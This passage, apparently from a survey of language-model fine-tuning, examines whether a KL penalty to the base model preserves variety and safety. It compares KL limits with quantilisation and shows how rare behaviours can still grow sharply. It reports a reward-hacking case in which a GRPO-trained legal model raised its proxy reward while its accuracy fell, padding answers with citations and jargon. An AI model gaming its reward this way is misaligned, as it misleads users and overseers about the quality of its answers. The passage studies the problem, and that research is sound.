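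A forward-KL penalty to the base model doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model trained with this penalty can still collapse onto one strategy when the gap in reward between strategies is large compared with beta, the penalty's weight. Suppose the base model uses two strategies equally often, one earns 0.1 more reward than the other, and beta is 0.01. The weaker strategy's share falls to about 5% under the forward-KL penalty, and to about 0.005% under the usual reverse-KL penalty.

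### Whether staying close to the base model keeps it safe

Systems trained to win games in the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points. The online post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that language models do this less because their training only shifts probability from bad responses to good ones, in small steps. A model trained to carry a grandmother out of a burning building would therefore be unlikely to blow up the building to get her out faster, unless something similar had worked before. The post describes this as a tentative reading of how training objectives have developed, and notes that some risk remains.

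The idea resembles *quantilisation*, a safety proposal in which a system picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution's actions. This limits any increase in an action's probability to a fixed factor, and filtering does the same. If the base model succeeds 33.5% of the time, filtering at most triples the probability of any response, including a harmful one that the checker misses.

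A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because KL is an average. Filtering in that example produces a divergence of 1.09 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 10%. At 14 nats, the divergence of Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy, the same behaviour could become nearly certain. Such extreme increases would require training to favour that behaviour specifically, which a flaw in the reward can cause.

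*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. If that is an average per token, as is usual for GRPO, a 200-token answer would be about 1.5 nats from the base model. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also gained citations and legal jargon, and were on average 86 words longer.

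A KL penalty may also preserve the style of a text more than its content. For instance, Ziegler and colleagues' model with the reversed reward wrote explicit text fluently. Small changes to token probabilities can also have large consequences when a model acts over many steps, because one different choice early on can change the steps that follow.

The base model can also change between stages, in which case the total drift can keep growing even if every round stays within its limit, as with OAPL. Many recent runs, including the GRPO runs of Shenfeld and colleagues, have no KL penalty. Training on the model's own samples still tends to keep these policies fairly close to where they started, but the objective doesn't limit how far they can move.
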